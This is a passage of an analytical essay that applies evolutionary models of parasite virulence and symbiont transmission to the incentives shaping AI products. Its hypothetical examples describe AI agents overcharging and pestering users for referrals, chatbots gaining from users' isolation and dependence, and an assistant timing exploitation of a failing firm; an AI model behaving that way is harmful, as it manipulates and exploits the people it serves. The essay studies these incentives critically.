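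Ebert and Bull object more broadly that virulence may affect a parasite's success too little for selection to change it quickly. Poliovirus, for example, lives in the gut, and more than 99 per cent of infections cause no symptoms. It causes paralysis when it enters the nervous system, but it cannot spread to new hosts from there, so the damage gives it no advantage. Selection for faster spread therefore need not increase this damage, and because the damage is so rare, selection for longer infections hardly reduces it.

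They have more confidence in selection that acts directly on the harm. The diphtheria bacterium has a form that makes a toxin and a form that does not, and the toxin probably helps the bacterium grow and spread by inflaming the throat. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin alone, so in vaccinated people the toxic form uses resources to make a toxin that no longer helps it. That form became rarer where vaccination was widespread and returned when vaccination lapsed. On this view, developers who wanted less harmful AI would do better to find the harmful behaviour and remove the advantage it brings than to rely on the AI's general need for healthy users.

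### Growing and settled epidemics

R0 is the number of infections a host will cause, however long they take. While an epidemic is growing, speed also matters. The number of infected hosts grows at the rate β*S* − (μ + ν + γ), which is the rate of new infections minus the rate at which infections end. R0 is the ratio of these two rates and the growth rate is the difference between them, so one strain can have a higher growth rate than another but a lower R0.

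Imagine two AI agents that keep accounts for small businesses. The steady agent does careful work. Each month, for every client it has, it gains 0.10 new clients through recommendations and loses 0.02. The pushy agent overcharges its clients and gets them to send invitations to everyone they know. It gains 0.60 and loses 0.50. Dividing gains by losses gives the steady agent an R0 of 5 and the pushy one an R0 of 1.2. But while nearly all potential clients are still available, the pushy agent grows faster, with a net monthly gain of 0.10 clients per existing client, compared with 0.08 for the steady agent.

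When half the people in the market are no longer available, each agent's gains halve but its losses stay the same. The steady agent still grows by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 a month, but the pushy agent shrinks by 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The pushy agent needs five-sixths of the market to be available to hold its numbers, while the steady agent needs only a fifth. As the steady agent fills the market, it leaves too few people available for the pushy agent to hold its numbers. For the same reason, selection favours the strain with the highest R0 in a settled population, at least in simple models where strains do not compete inside one host.

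In this example the pushy agent loses its advantage when the two agents have taken only 4 per cent of the market, but reaching that point takes years if both start small. If each starts with 100 clients in a market of 10 million, and people who leave can sign up again, it takes about seven years. By then the pushy agent, which treats all its clients badly, has more than four times as many as the steady one.

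*Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect with phage λ, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The ordinary virus mostly inserts its genes into the bacterium's DNA and lies dormant, so the cell copies the virus each time it divides. A mutant with a single genetic change mostly kills the cell and releases new particles that can infect other cells. An infected cell can't be infected again by the same kind of virus, so susceptible cells run out as the virus spreads.

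The team kept bacteria growing in vessels with a continuous flow of nutrients and introduced both viruses in equal numbers. In vessels where 1 per cent of the cells were infected at the start, the epidemic reached nearly every cell in about ten hours. The killer strain gained on the milder one for the first seven hours, then lost ground. In vessels where every cell was infected at the start, the killer strain declined from the outset. In a second experiment, with starting points of 1, 10 and 99 per cent, the killer strain reached a lower peak when more cells were infected at the start.

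This is strong evidence, because Berngruber and colleagues derived the predictions before the experiment, from a mathematical model that used measured properties of the two strains. But the milder virus did better later mainly because it passed from infected cells to their daughter cells, which many parasites cannot do. The researchers expect a similar reversal wherever faster spread has some other drawback, such as a shorter infection.

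Growth may also change a symbiont in ways that don't depend on a trade-off. Visher and colleagues point out that a virus new to humans is usually bad at spreading among them, and may be able to get better at it without becoming more virulent. Chance also matters greatly while infections are few, since one traveller can carry a poorly adapted strain to a new city. Early AI products probably had similar room for improvement and could become more useful and more popular at once. We can infer little from such a period about what will happen when easy improvements run out and a product can gain more users only by harming those it has.

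How harmful a strain becomes also depends on how far its hosts travel. When they rarely travel, a harmful strain soon runs out of uninfected hosts nearby. Cressler and colleagues report that restricted movement led to milder strains in theory and in several experiments with viruses of bacteria. Software is rarely confined to one area in this way. An agent that has worn out its clients in one town can look for others anywhere that people speak a language it can use, so a local shortage of people would restrain it less than it restrains a virus.

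### Harm that costs the symbiont nothing

Even where a trade-off exists, it limits only harm that interferes with the symbiont's use of its host. The denominator of the R0 formula includes deaths and recoveries but not pain, poverty or lost offspring. Cressler and colleagues explain that most models leave out damage to a host's fertility because, in a well-mixed population, such damage doesn't matter to the parasite unless it also affects transmission.

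The bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa* castrates the water fleas it infects and eventually kills them, releasing its spores only when they die. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* (Ben‐Ami, 2017) reports spore counts from 938 infected fleas. Fleas that died early contained few spores. Counts rose to a peak in fleas that died at an intermediate age, then levelled off or dipped before climbing past that peak in the longest-lived fleas. The parasite therefore did quite well by keeping its host alive. But a castrated flea cannot reproduce however long it lives, and a measure of virulence based on death leaves out that harm.

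Some damage even prolongs an infection. In *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021) infected rainbow trout with strains of a virus that destroys their kidneys and spleen, and measured how much virus each fish released over 30 days. In the pair of strains that differed most, one killed 30 per cent of the fish and the other 85 per cent. The deadlier strains had the overall advantage. The fish released most of their virus in the first few days, before many had died, and survivors of a deadlier strain took longer to recover.

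Trout farmers destroy whole ponds of fish when deaths reach a set level. When Wargo and colleagues added culling to a model based on their measurements, the milder strains did better. The rule that losing hosts for other reasons favours more harm doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the losses fall equally on mild and harmful strains. A cull triggered by deaths falls mostly on the harmful ones.

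Marek's disease, a viral infection of poultry, shows what happens when a virus can harm its host without losing it. The vaccine keeps infected chickens alive but does not stop them from spreading the virus. Since vaccination began in the 1950s, the virus has become more virulent, and Cressler and colleagues cite evidence that vaccinated birds sustain strains that would otherwise die out. A family that pays the rent of a relative who has neglected his job for a chatbot may have a similar effect. Their help is good for him, but it also means that the chatbot never loses him as a user because of his neglect.

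For most human diseases, death is probably too rare to restrain the parasite much. Kennedy shows this by rewriting the formula in terms of *F*, the fraction of infections that kill. Since *F* = ν/(μ + ν + γ), the formula becomes

R0 = (β*S*/(μ + γ)) × (1 − *F*).

If a disease kills nobody, a new strain that kills one patient in a hundred loses only 1 per cent of its R0, which a gain of slightly more than 1 per cent in transmission would offset. By this reasoning, a common cold virus could increase its R0 by becoming as deadly as COVID-19 if it also spread slightly more easily. Because no cold virus has done so, Kennedy infers that something else limits their virulence.

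Kennedy suggests that harm reduces transmission because it gets noticed. People who feel ill stay at home, and others avoid those who look ill. If a fraction *D* of infections is noticeable and each of these loses a fraction *f* of its transmission, R0 is multiplied by (1 − *fD*). A five-day cold that keeps the average patient at home for one day loses a fifth of its chances to spread, so it would have to be a quarter more infectious to make up for it. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, people with flu-like illness reduced their daily contacts by 75 per cent. Kennedy's explanation needs more direct tests, since few researchers have measured how death, detection and transmission vary together. It also has a limit that matters for AI, since a symbiont can avoid this loss of transmission by becoming harder to notice without becoming less harmful.

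### A subscription assistant and a companion chatbot

For an AI product, β*S* is the rate at which each user brings in new ones, by recommending the product or paying fees that fund its advertising. Users leave for unrelated reasons (μ), because the product has harmed them too much to continue (ν), or because they decide they can do without it (γ). Harm that does not drive users away, deter newcomers or reduce the product's earnings is outside the formula, and selection will not remove it.

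If the AI assistant's mistakes bankrupted the bookkeeper, she would stop paying for it, so the model predicts some restraint about such mistakes. It also predicts restraint about errors that she would notice and complain about to other business owners. But she needs only enough income to cover the monthly fee. She could lose a good deal of money to the assistant's mediocre advice and still pay, especially if she blamed the losses on a bad year. Mistakes that harm her customers or her clerk may not reduce the assistant's income at all.

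Clients' loss of skill could even help the assistant spread. Suppose that each month 1 per cent of clients leave for unrelated reasons and 4 per cent decide to do their own books again, so that subscriptions last 20 months on average. A new version takes over so much of the work that clients forget how to do it. Now only 1 per cent a month feel able to return to doing their own books, and the average subscription lasts 50 months. Even if this version earned half as many recommendations a month, its R0 would be a quarter higher. Forgetting a skill can be harmless, as it is for most people who no longer do long division, but it harms a client when the assistant fails or its price doubles and she has no other way to do her accounts.

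A companion chatbot depends mainly on its user returning and, if it charges a fee, continuing to pay. Exhaustion that put him in hospital would interrupt his visits, and losing his income might end the subscription, although he could keep using a chatbot funded by advertisements. Losing his friends, by contrast, would give him more free evenings to spend with the chatbot and leave fewer people to notice that something was wrong. In the model's terms, the infection would last longer and be harder to detect. He would also have fewer people to recommend the chatbot to, so isolation benefits a product most when it gains new users through advertising.

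A company could test these predictions by tracking users' sleep, savings and friendships alongside their subscriptions. If people whose lives got worse cancelled sooner and fewer of their acquaintances signed up, then dependence on users would be creating some pressure against the harm. There would be no such pressure if they stayed as long as other users and just as many of their acquaintances signed up.

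## Reproducing through the host's success or by reaching new hosts

A parasite can castrate its host and still do well, as *Pasteuria ramosa* does in water fleas, because it doesn't spread through the host's young. If it could infect a water flea only through the flea's mother, castration would end the parasite's line in one generation. A symbiont with vertical transmission, from parent to offspring, loses a chance to spread with every offspring its host fails to have. This is the main reason biologists expect some symbionts to become milder, and perhaps even useful to their hosts.

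### How help returns to the helper

A symbiont whose reproduction stays tied to its host benefits from helping that host. Biologists call this partner fidelity feedback. For example, one aphid's *Buchnera* bacteria might make slightly more of a scarce amino acid than her neighbour's, which takes material they could have used to divide. But the better-fed aphid has twelve young while her neighbour has ten, and all of them inherit their mother's bacteria. The higher-producing strain now lives in twelve aphids and the other in ten. If the same advantage holds for ten generations, the higher-producing strain will outnumber the other by about six to one.

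A helpful strain benefits because the aphid's additional young carry it, so she doesn't have to recognise good bacteria or reward them. If young aphids picked up their bacteria from the leaves they fed on, a less helpful strain would gain as much from the larger family without giving up anything to produce it. Lo and Zhao's model of AI and humanity has this flaw built into it, since every AI lineage shares in the human prosperity that one helpful lineage made sacrifices to produce.

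### Two routes in one formula

Most symbionts that pass from parent to offspring can also reach unrelated hosts, so selection has to weigh one route against the other. A simple formula shows how. Suppose that a host free of exploitation has one surviving offspring on average, and that exploitation at level *x*, between 0 and 1, costs it that fraction of its offspring. Each offspring inherits the symbiont with probability *v*. Exploitation also helps the symbiont reach unrelated hosts, with diminishing returns, so that it gains *h*√*x* of them, where *h* is the number it would reach at full exploitation. The number of new hosts is then

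W(*x*) = *v*(1 − *x*) + *h*√*x*.

Each small increase in *x* loses *v* for every unit of exploitation added and gains *h*/(2√*x*). The two are equal at

*x** = (*h*/2*v*)².

When every offspring inherits the symbiont, *v* = 1. If *h* is 0.4, the best level of exploitation for the symbiont is then 0.04, and the host loses one offspring in 25. If *h* is 1, the best level is 0.25, and the host loses a quarter of its offspring. When *h* is 0.4, a strain that exploits at 0.04 gets 1.04 new hosts, while one that exploits at 0.25 gets only 0.95. When *h* is 1, the first strain gets 1.16 and the second gets 1.25. Once *h* reaches 2, the most successful strain leaves its host with no offspring.

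Unlike in the R0 model without vertical transmission, a shortage of susceptible hosts changes the best level of virulence here. It lowers *h* but not *v*, so the restrained strain does better relative to its rivals. A rule that made it harder for an AI product to find new users could therefore make the product better for its existing users, but only if the product also gained copies when those users prospered.

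The result depends partly on the assumed square root, which makes the first trace of exploitation so beneficial to the symbiont that some exploitation is favored whenever *h* is above zero. If the symbiont's spread rose in simple proportion to exploitation, W would be *v* + (*h* − *v*)*x*. The best strain would then do no harm when *h* was below *v* and as much as possible when it was above, and a small change in opportunities could switch it from one extreme to the other. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but neither can be used to predict how much harm a real symbiont will do.

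### Less harm is not yet help

The lowest value that *x* can take is zero, which describes a harmless passenger. Whether selection goes further and favours help is a separate calculation. If helping costs the symbiont *k* copies and gives its host *g* more offspring, each of which inherits the symbiont with probability *v*, then helping pays only if

*vg* > *k*.

Suppose that when a symbiont helps its host, it makes 0.1 fewer copies of itself and the host has 0.2 more offspring. At *v* = 0.9 the symbiont gets back 0.18 copies through those offspring, so the helpful strain spreads. At *v* = 0.4 it gets back only 0.08, so the helpful strain dies out, even though the host benefits just as much.

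If a symbiont spreads only from parent to offspring, and each offspring of an infected host inherits it with a probability of 0.9, infected hosts must have at least 11 per cent more offspring than uninfected ones, or the symbiont becomes rarer in every generation. Cressler and colleagues explain that theorists expect purely vertical transmission to be very rare for this reason. A symbiont can escape extinction by protecting its host against something worse, such as a deadlier parasite. It can also skew its host's reproduction in its own favour, as the insect bacterium *Wolbachia* does. The long-standing vertical symbionts that biologists find today are therefore a biased sample, because many that neither helped their hosts nor skewed their reproduction will have disappeared.

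### Forcing a symbiont to take one route

Researchers can test the theory by closing one of the two routes and observing how the symbiont evolves. Bull, Molineux and Rice did this in 1991 with phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *The evolution of transmission mode* (Antonovics, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the phages became less virulent and lost the ability to infect new bacteria when the experimenters promoted vertical transmission. In a later experiment, a bacterium that lives inside the single-celled *Paramecium* lost nearly all of its ability to infect new hosts under conditions that favoured vertical transmission. Such a loss makes the partnership more secure, because a symbiont that can no longer infect new hosts gains nothing by exploiting its current host to reach them.

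*Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off* (Messenger, Molineux and Bull, 1999) describes an experiment with f1, a phage that weakens a bacterium without killing it and passes to the daughter cells when the bacterium divides. At set intervals, every phage had to infect new hosts. In between, the phages could spread only vertically, when their hosts divided. Cressler and colleagues count this among several experiments in which more vertical transmission led to lower virulence and more horizontal transmission led to higher virulence.

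An experiment with a plant virus gave a less symmetrical result. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) studied cucumber mosaic virus, which aphids carry between plants and which also passes through seeds. They infected five plants of the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* with each of three strains. From each plant they bred three lines of virus for five rounds: one that moved only through seeds, one that moved only between unrelated plants, and one that alternated. They measured virulence as the share of a plant's seed weight that infection destroyed.

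| Virus strain | Original virus | After seed transmission | After plant-to-plant transmission | After alternating | Seed-transmitted virus in plants that evolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fny | 75% | 58% | 74% | 56% | 33% |
| LS | 76% | 60% | 78% | 62% | 28% |
| De72 | 68% | 60% | 70% | 61% | 35% |

The first four columns of figures come from plants grown from the original seed stock, so only the virus had changed. Seed transmission made the Fny and LS strains clearly milder, and alternating the two routes made them milder by about the same amount. The smaller declines in De72's virulence could be due to chance. Plant-to-plant transmission made no strain significantly more virulent. Perhaps the virus was already well adapted to that route, since aphids spread it between plants in nature.

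The last column shows how much of the improvement came from the host. In plants descended from the fifth round of seed transmission, the same virus lines destroyed only about a third of the seed. The plants had also adapted, which weakened their resistance to the original virus.

Even the milder virus was far from being a mutualist. In plants from the original stock, Fny and LS ended up infecting about 12 per cent of an infected plant's seeds, up from 2 or 3 per cent at the start. At that rate, a virus that spread only through seeds would need its host to produce about eight times as many seeds as a healthy plant to persist, but these infected plants produced fewer than half as many. In the wild, the virus would soon die out without aphids to spread it. It lasted in the experiment because *Arabidopsis* produces many seeds and the researchers continued each line from infected ones.

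Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) ran a much longer selection experiment, reported in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*. Their symbiont, *Parachlamydia acanthamoebae*, lives inside amoebae and is related to the bacterium that causes chlamydia. It passes to both cells when an amoeba divides, and it also releases infectious particles that can enter other amoebae. Under the vertical regime, the team removed the released particles every day and added no new amoebae. Under the horizontal regime, they collected the particles once a week, used them to infect fresh amoebae, and discarded the old hosts. After 14 months, or 525 symbiont generations under the vertical regime and 560 under the horizontal, they put both kinds of symbiont into amoebae that had not been exposed to either.

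Amoebae with the horizontally transmitted symbionts grew about half as fast as uninfected ones. These symbionts had become better at entering host cells, reaching twice the numbers of the vertical line within six hours, and each host cell released more of them. Most of the difference arose from variants that were already present. Of 1,436 genetic variants in the founding population, 1,161 became markedly more common under horizontal than under vertical transmission, while the team found only nine new variants in the horizontal line. A population that seems mild may therefore already contain the variants that can make it harmful, and a change in transmission route can make them more common.

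Amoebae with the vertically transmitted symbionts grew as fast as uninfected ones, so after five hundred generations of depending on the host's reproduction, the symbionts did no measurable harm or good. This would be expected if helping the host reduced a symbiont's own reproduction overall, or if no helpful variant ever arose.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, studied algae that live in jellyfish and feed them with the products of photosynthesis. When the researchers made the algae pass from parent to offspring, selection favoured cooperation. When they forced the algae to infect unrelated jellyfish, the algae multiplied faster inside their hosts, which grew less and had fewer young. Yet wild algae remain helpful even though young jellyfish mostly pick them up from the sea rather than from their parents. Something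 in the wild that was missing from the experiment must keep the algae cooperative, possibly the jellyfish's ability to reject poor partners.

Experiments of this kind do not always give the predicted results. Antonovics and colleagues describe one on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria inherit from their parent cell and also pass to their neighbours. The plasmids spent 500 generations in bacterial populations of different densities, which should have favoured different routes of transmission, but they showed no response. In another experiment, a barley virus became more virulent after horizontal transmission and less virulent after vertical transmission, as expected. But its virulence did not correlate with the amount of virus in the plant, so something other than simple overgrowth must have caused the harm.

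These experiments are good evidence that blocking horizontal transmission reduces harm. The effect appears in viruses, bacteria and algae, with hosts as different as amoebae and jellyfish. Cressler and colleagues also describe a comparison from nature, where the nematode worms that spread most between unrelated fig wasps harm them most. The evidence that vertical transmission turns a harmful symbiont into a helpful one is much weaker.

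### Helpful symbionts from outside the family

Many mutualists are exceptions to the simple rule that spreading to new hosts favors exploitation. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, list the fungi that feed plant roots, the bacteria of the human gut and the algae of corals among those that regularly spread between unrelated hosts. Some mutualists have no vertical transmission at all. If the rule always held, these partnerships should have collapsed.

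Helpful symbionts can survive if the trait that helps the host also helps them spread. The bobtail squid takes up glowing bacteria from seawater, and the brighter strains also colonise squid more successfully. The marine worm *Olavius algarvensis* has no organs for getting rid of waste, and bacteria inside it live on that waste, so the more they eat, the better off the worm is. Hosts can also create the link by admitting only useful partners. If helping brings the symbiont *s* additional unrelated hosts, the earlier formula changes so that helping is favoured when *vg* + *s* > *k*. A symbiont with no vertical transmission can therefore still evolve to help if *s* is large enough.

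Shapiro and Turner built this link between helping and spreading into a model of susceptible and infected hosts, and varied how many uninfected hosts arrived from elsewhere. When the link was strong, more arrivals favoured more helpful symbionts. In such cases, more vertical transmission, from hosts to their offspring, could favour less helpful ones because it left fewer uninfected hosts for a helpful symbiont to infect.

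For AI, this means that whether horizontal spread is harmful depends on what new users respond to. If the bookkeeper's friends adopt her assistant because they can see that her accounts are in order, a maker that wants new customers has a reason to keep them in order. If they adopt it because it pestered her into sending them invitations, the maker has a reason to make it pester her.

An experiment with the phage M13 seems at first to be an exception to the theory. M13 infects *E. coli* without killing it, passes to daughter cells and releases particles that infect other cells. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) found to their surprise that infected bacteria multiplied faster than uninfected ones in their growth plates, so the phage was a mutualist before the experiment began. They then ran four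 treatments of 18 populations each for 20 rounds. Depending on the treatment, fresh uninfected bacteria made up none, about 1 per cent, about 50 per cent or all of the bacteria at the start of each round. In the last case, they transferred only the phage.

The partnership survived more opportunity for horizontal transmission. The fastest-growing bacteria at the end were infected ones from populations where the phage had used both routes, and they had improved more than bacteria that evolved without any phage. But when the team put the evolved phage into the original strain of *E. coli*, it no longer helped that strain and even reduced its growth.

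Whether this counts as an exception depends on which host one measures. The phage became more harmful to an unchanged host, the measure Herrera and colleagues used for their phage, but its partnership with the bacteria that lived with it thrived. Testing an AI system on its long-standing users could mislead in the same way. They may have learned to check its figures and ignore its flattery, and those who could not cope may have left, so their good results would be weak evidence of how the system affects new users.

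In 15 of the 18 populations that received no fresh bacteria, the researchers could recover no free phage at the end. The phage may have disappeared, or it may have stopped making particles that could leave the cell. Theory allows for both outcomes when a symbiont has no new hosts to infect.

### When most hosts already have a symbiont

A symbiont that uses both routes leaves fewer uninfected hosts as it spreads. Once most hosts are infected, and if none can take in a second strain, nearly all its new hosts will be the offspring of infected ones. In the formula, suppose that *h* starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the share of hosts still uninfected, while *v* stays at 1. The best level of exploitation is then 0.25 at the start, 0.04 when 60 per cent of hosts are infected, and zero when all are.

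Cressler and colleagues conclude from models of this kind that adding a second route of transmission should lower virulence in the long run, whichever route is more common. Any increase in transmission makes infection more common, which makes the host's offspring more important to the parasite. The phage λ experiment, in which the killer strain's share rose early and then fell, fits this prediction, which is most reliable when hosts reproduce quickly and cannot carry several strains at once. Restricted movement can also lower virulence. Phage λ did better by lying dormant when researchers grew bacteria on an undisturbed surface, where nearby bacteria were soon all infected, but not when they kept mixing the bacteria.

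AI products will not necessarily become milder as the market fills up. Once nearly every small firm has an AI assistant, a seller can find new business only in the growth of the firms it already serves or among its rivals' customers. If customers rarely switch, growth within existing firms matters more, as it does for a symbiont whose neighbours are all infected. But customers who cannot easily switch also cannot easily leave, and they pay their fees whether or not their firms grow. Unlike a phage in a fully infected population, which gains nothing from a bacterium that never divides, a software company can stay very profitable with customers who never expand.

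Cressler and colleagues also cite evidence that some parasites rely on vertical transmission while their hosts multiply quickly, then shift to horizontal transmission when the host population stagnates or shrinks. Partner fidelity feedback therefore protects a host only while its partner can gain from the host's future success. A business assistant could similarly give sound advice to a growing firm, then press the owner for referrals and a last round of fees once the firm began to fail. An agent that could read the firm's accounts could time the change quite precisely.

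### Beliefs learned from parents and from strangers

People sometimes extend the same reasoning to culture. A belief that children learn only from their parents depends on there being children to teach, so a belief that ruined families should die out with them. A chain letter or a fraudulent investment scheme can spread as long as it keeps reaching new people. By this argument, what we learn at home should be less harmful than what we learn from people we hardly know.

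This is partly right. A creed that demands celibacy from all its followers cannot last by inheritance and has to recruit. But the experiments on phages and algae do not test the claim about culture, and there are good reasons to doubt it as a general rule. Vertical transmission favors practices that help people have descendants, even if those practices make their lives worse. For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, which crippled the girls, in the widespread belief that it would help them marry. The practice passed down within families. If it did help daughters marry, they would have been more likely to have children and pass it on, which would have kept it going despite the harm.

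Children also have little chance to compare what their parents teach with anything else, whereas adults can reject a stranger's idea. Much of the most useful knowledge, such as how to prevent infection, has spread largely between unrelated people who saw that it worked. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that practices borrowed from other groups can transform people's living conditions within a few generations, far faster than most inherited change, for better or worse. To support the general claim, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar beliefs that spread by different routes and measure how they affect the people who hold them. Until then, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about beliefs that affect survival and family size, but a poor guide to other beliefs.

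### Copies that depend on a user's prosperity

An AI system would have something like vertical transmission if it gained copies because its present user did well, and if those copies were of the version that had helped. For example, if the bookkeeper does well enough to hire a clerk and buys a second licence, the assistant gains a copy through her success. A renewed subscription doesn't count, because the assistant only keeps a host it already had. Among common ways of selling software, charging for each employee who uses it is probably the closest to the biological model.

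Even so, very little of the user's gain returns to the assistant's maker. Suppose a more careful version of the assistant costs its maker $50 a year more per client to run and raises the average client's profit by $1,000. If clients spend 3 per cent of that gain on further licences, the maker gets back $30 and loses money by being careful. If its contract gave it 10 per cent of the gain, it would get back $100, and the careful version would pay for itself. This is the condition *vg* > *k* with money in place of copies. Each client gains $1,000 in both cases, but the maker profits from being careful only if it receives more than 5 per cent of that gain.

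A share of profits would strengthen the feedback, but that feedback would reflect only profits. The assistant could raise them by underpaying the clerk or hiding income from the tax office. It could also favour clients who were about to prosper anyway. Vertical transmission has the same limitation in biology, where it protects only the host's capacity to reproduce.

It is hard to find an equivalent of vertical transmission for a companion chatbot. A man who gets his job and his friends back does not create a second user by doing so, and he may well close his account. His recovery could bring in new users only if he credited the chatbot and told other people, which would be a form of horizontal transmission that rewards helping the user.

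Companies could also tie reproduction to users' success by letting satisfied users determine which version of a model has successors. They already do this in part when they train models on people's ratings of answers. But users rate an answer within seconds, and the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear. Companies also pool ratings from many people, so they can favor a version that slightly pleases most users even if it badly harms a few. A company could test versions better by asking users a year later how their work, health and friendships had fared, and developing only the versions whose users had done best. It would also have to ask people who had stopped using the product, because they might include those it harmed most. This selective breeding for users' welfare would last only as long as the company chose to continue it.

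Software also lacks the safeguard that appeared in the phage and *Paramecium* experiments, where symbionts that had lived by vertical transmission lost the ability to infect new hosts. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them to a new machine as easily after the model has served one firm for ten years as on the first day. Even if an assistant's success has long followed that of its users, a change in how it is sold could suddenly allow it to spread horizontally. As the amoeba experiment showed, variants suited to horizontal transmission may already be present.

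### From parent to child

The most literal form of vertical transmission would be for children to inherit an AI system from their parents. The evolutionary biologist Rainey considers this as part of a larger question about whether people and AI could merge into a new kind of evolutionary individual. Such mergers have happened before. Single cells gave rise to bodies whose cells now mostly reproduce together, and two ancient microbes combined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. Rainey counts a merged whole as an individual when it reproduces, varies and passes on its traits, so that selection acts on the whole instead of on each partner separately.

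He describes three routes by which AI might reach this point. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and influence human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live. He thinks present language models broadly fit this description. In the second, AI systems become lineages that copy themselves and compete, and some form partnerships with people, as microbes did with other microbes. These lineages could develop interests of their own, so the partnerships would need a way to police them.

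In the third route, society ensures that every child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. A stable rule for passing the system on is enough, provided the child's copy keeps some of what the parents' copies had learned. The system doesn't have to enter anyone's body or genes. Families would then differ in their AI systems as well as their genes, and combinations of the two that left more descendants would become more common. Rainey points out that parents already hand down devices and use their own data and subscriptions to set up their children's accounts.

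He presents all this as speculation, and current practice is far from it. A tablet that a child inherits runs whatever model its maker currently supplies. If parents hand down an assistant about every 25 years and the maker replaces the model every year, the model changes about 25 times per generation. Any selection between families would be far too slow to compete with those changes. A store of memories and instructions that survived each replacement could carry more from one generation to the next, but the maker would still control how each new model used it.

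Inheritance of this kind might also reward the wrong thing, since an assistant that multiplied with its users' descendants would gain from large families whether or not the parents wanted them. It might encourage users to marry early and discourage careers that left no time for children. None of this would count as harm in the formula for W, which measures a host's success by its number of offspring.

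Rainey argues that people in a partnership with AI could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because selection on a partnership favours whatever makes the whole succeed, no matter which partner is in charge. In the merger that produced the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome. Their reproduction is very closely tied and the mitochondrion is indispensable, but it has almost no independence left.

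The fact that people made AI would not protect them either, because a lineage that arises within its host can harm that host as readily as one that comes from outside. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. These began as cells of a single animal's body, escaped its control, and now spread from one devil to another as parasites.

Rainey sees a nearer possibility in business. Firms compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, training and ways of making decisions in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into a new office and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would be much like the first, and competition would favour the combinations of AI and people that copied themselves most reliably. This could happen within years because it does not depend on human generations,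 and the AI would truly reproduce through its host's success. But the host would be the firm, not the people working in it. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. The assistant could therefore be very good for the bookkeeper's business, while the clerk kept her job only as long as she followed its instructions.

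## Spread through posts, training data and other machines

Some parasites can spread without contact between hosts. Cholera bacteria leave a patient in his diarrhoea and reach other people through their drinking water, which is called environmental transmission. Malaria spreads by vector transmission, in which an animal, here a mosquito, carries the parasite from one host to another. By either route, a patient too ill to leave his bed can infect people he never meets. An AI persona may spread in similar ways. If a user posts his chatbot's messages every night, strangers can read and copy them, whatever happens to him later.

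### Spreading from a sickbed

Ewald argued that parasites carried by mosquitoes should be more harmful than those that need their hosts to meet, and the same argument applies to parasites carried by water. He also predicted that parasites should harm their vectors less than their main hosts, since a malaria parasite is much less likely to spread if its mosquito cannot fly.

Ewald later extended the argument to "cultural vectors", human customs and arrangements that carry a parasite away from a patient who cannot move. In a cholera outbreak, relatives may wash a patient's sheets in a river that supplies a village downstream. Nurses with unwashed hands can spread an infection among hospital patients who never get up. If Ewald is right, clean water should make cholera milder as well as rarer, because it removes the advantage of strains that spread from the sickbed. Cressler and colleagues report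 that cholera strains from places and times with better sanitation were less virulent, though such places also differ in other ways.

Internet forums, search engines and the programs that collect web pages to train AI models would count as cultural vectors for text, because they pass on a post whether or not its author is well.

### The Curse of the Pharaoh

A parasite that survives for a long time outside its host might be able to do more damage, since it can wait for another host. Biologists call this hypothesis the Curse of the Pharaoh, after Lord Carnarvon, who died mysteriously after entering the tomb of Tutankhamun.

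The first mathematical models gave it only limited support. If a parasite spreads only through spores that its hosts shed, and the spores of every strain come to last twice as long, each strain's R0 roughly doubles and their ranking stays the same, as it did when the number of susceptible hosts changed. Durable spores mainly raise the rate of infection, which affects the evolution of virulence only while an epidemic is growing. In later models, durability does favour more harmful strains if the parasite spreads both by contact and through the environment, if it spreads only after its host dies, or if several strains can infect one host. Cressler and colleagues conclude that more environmental transmission should lead to more virulence in most circumstances.

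A second route of transmission can give the harsher strain the advantage. In the earlier table of R0 values, a strain with a virulence of 0.2 a week caused 3.3 new infections by contact, and one with a virulence of 0.4 caused 3.0. Suppose that hosts die of other causes at a rate of 0.02 a week and recover at a rate of 0.08, and that each host who dies leaves behind material that infects *E* more people. Death ends 73 per cent of infections with the milder strain and 84 per cent with the harsher one, so each infection leads to a total of 3.3 + 0.73*E* new infections with the milder strain and 3.0 + 0.84*E* with the harsher one. If *E* is 1, the milder strain causes more infections, 4.1 compared with 3.8. If the material lasts long enough to raise *E* to 5, the harsher strain causes more, 7.2 compared with 7.0.

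The evidence comes mostly from comparisons between diseases. Among 16 microbes that infect the human airways, those that survive longest outside the body also tend to kill the largest share of patients. Smallpox and tuberculosis rank high on both measures, and common cold viruses rank low. But among 16 phages that infect *E. coli*, the more virulent ones survived for less time outside their hosts. In a laboratory experiment with an animal virus, lines that evolved to survive better outside cells became less virulent. Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that had directly changed how much a parasite relied on the environment and then tracked how its virulence evolved, so the hypothesis remains plausible but poorly tested.

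Ewald's two predictions about vectors have fared worse. In formal models, neither holds in general, because the outcome depends on how illness changes a parasite's chances of spreading as an infection goes on. Severe illness helps the parasite if mosquitoes bite a motionless patient more often, but not if his family puts him under a net as soon as he looks ill. Some comparisons of human diseases fit Ewald's view, but studies of plant parasites with insect vectors found little sign of the underlying trade-off. Nobody had compared how much a parasite harms its vector with how much it harms its main host.

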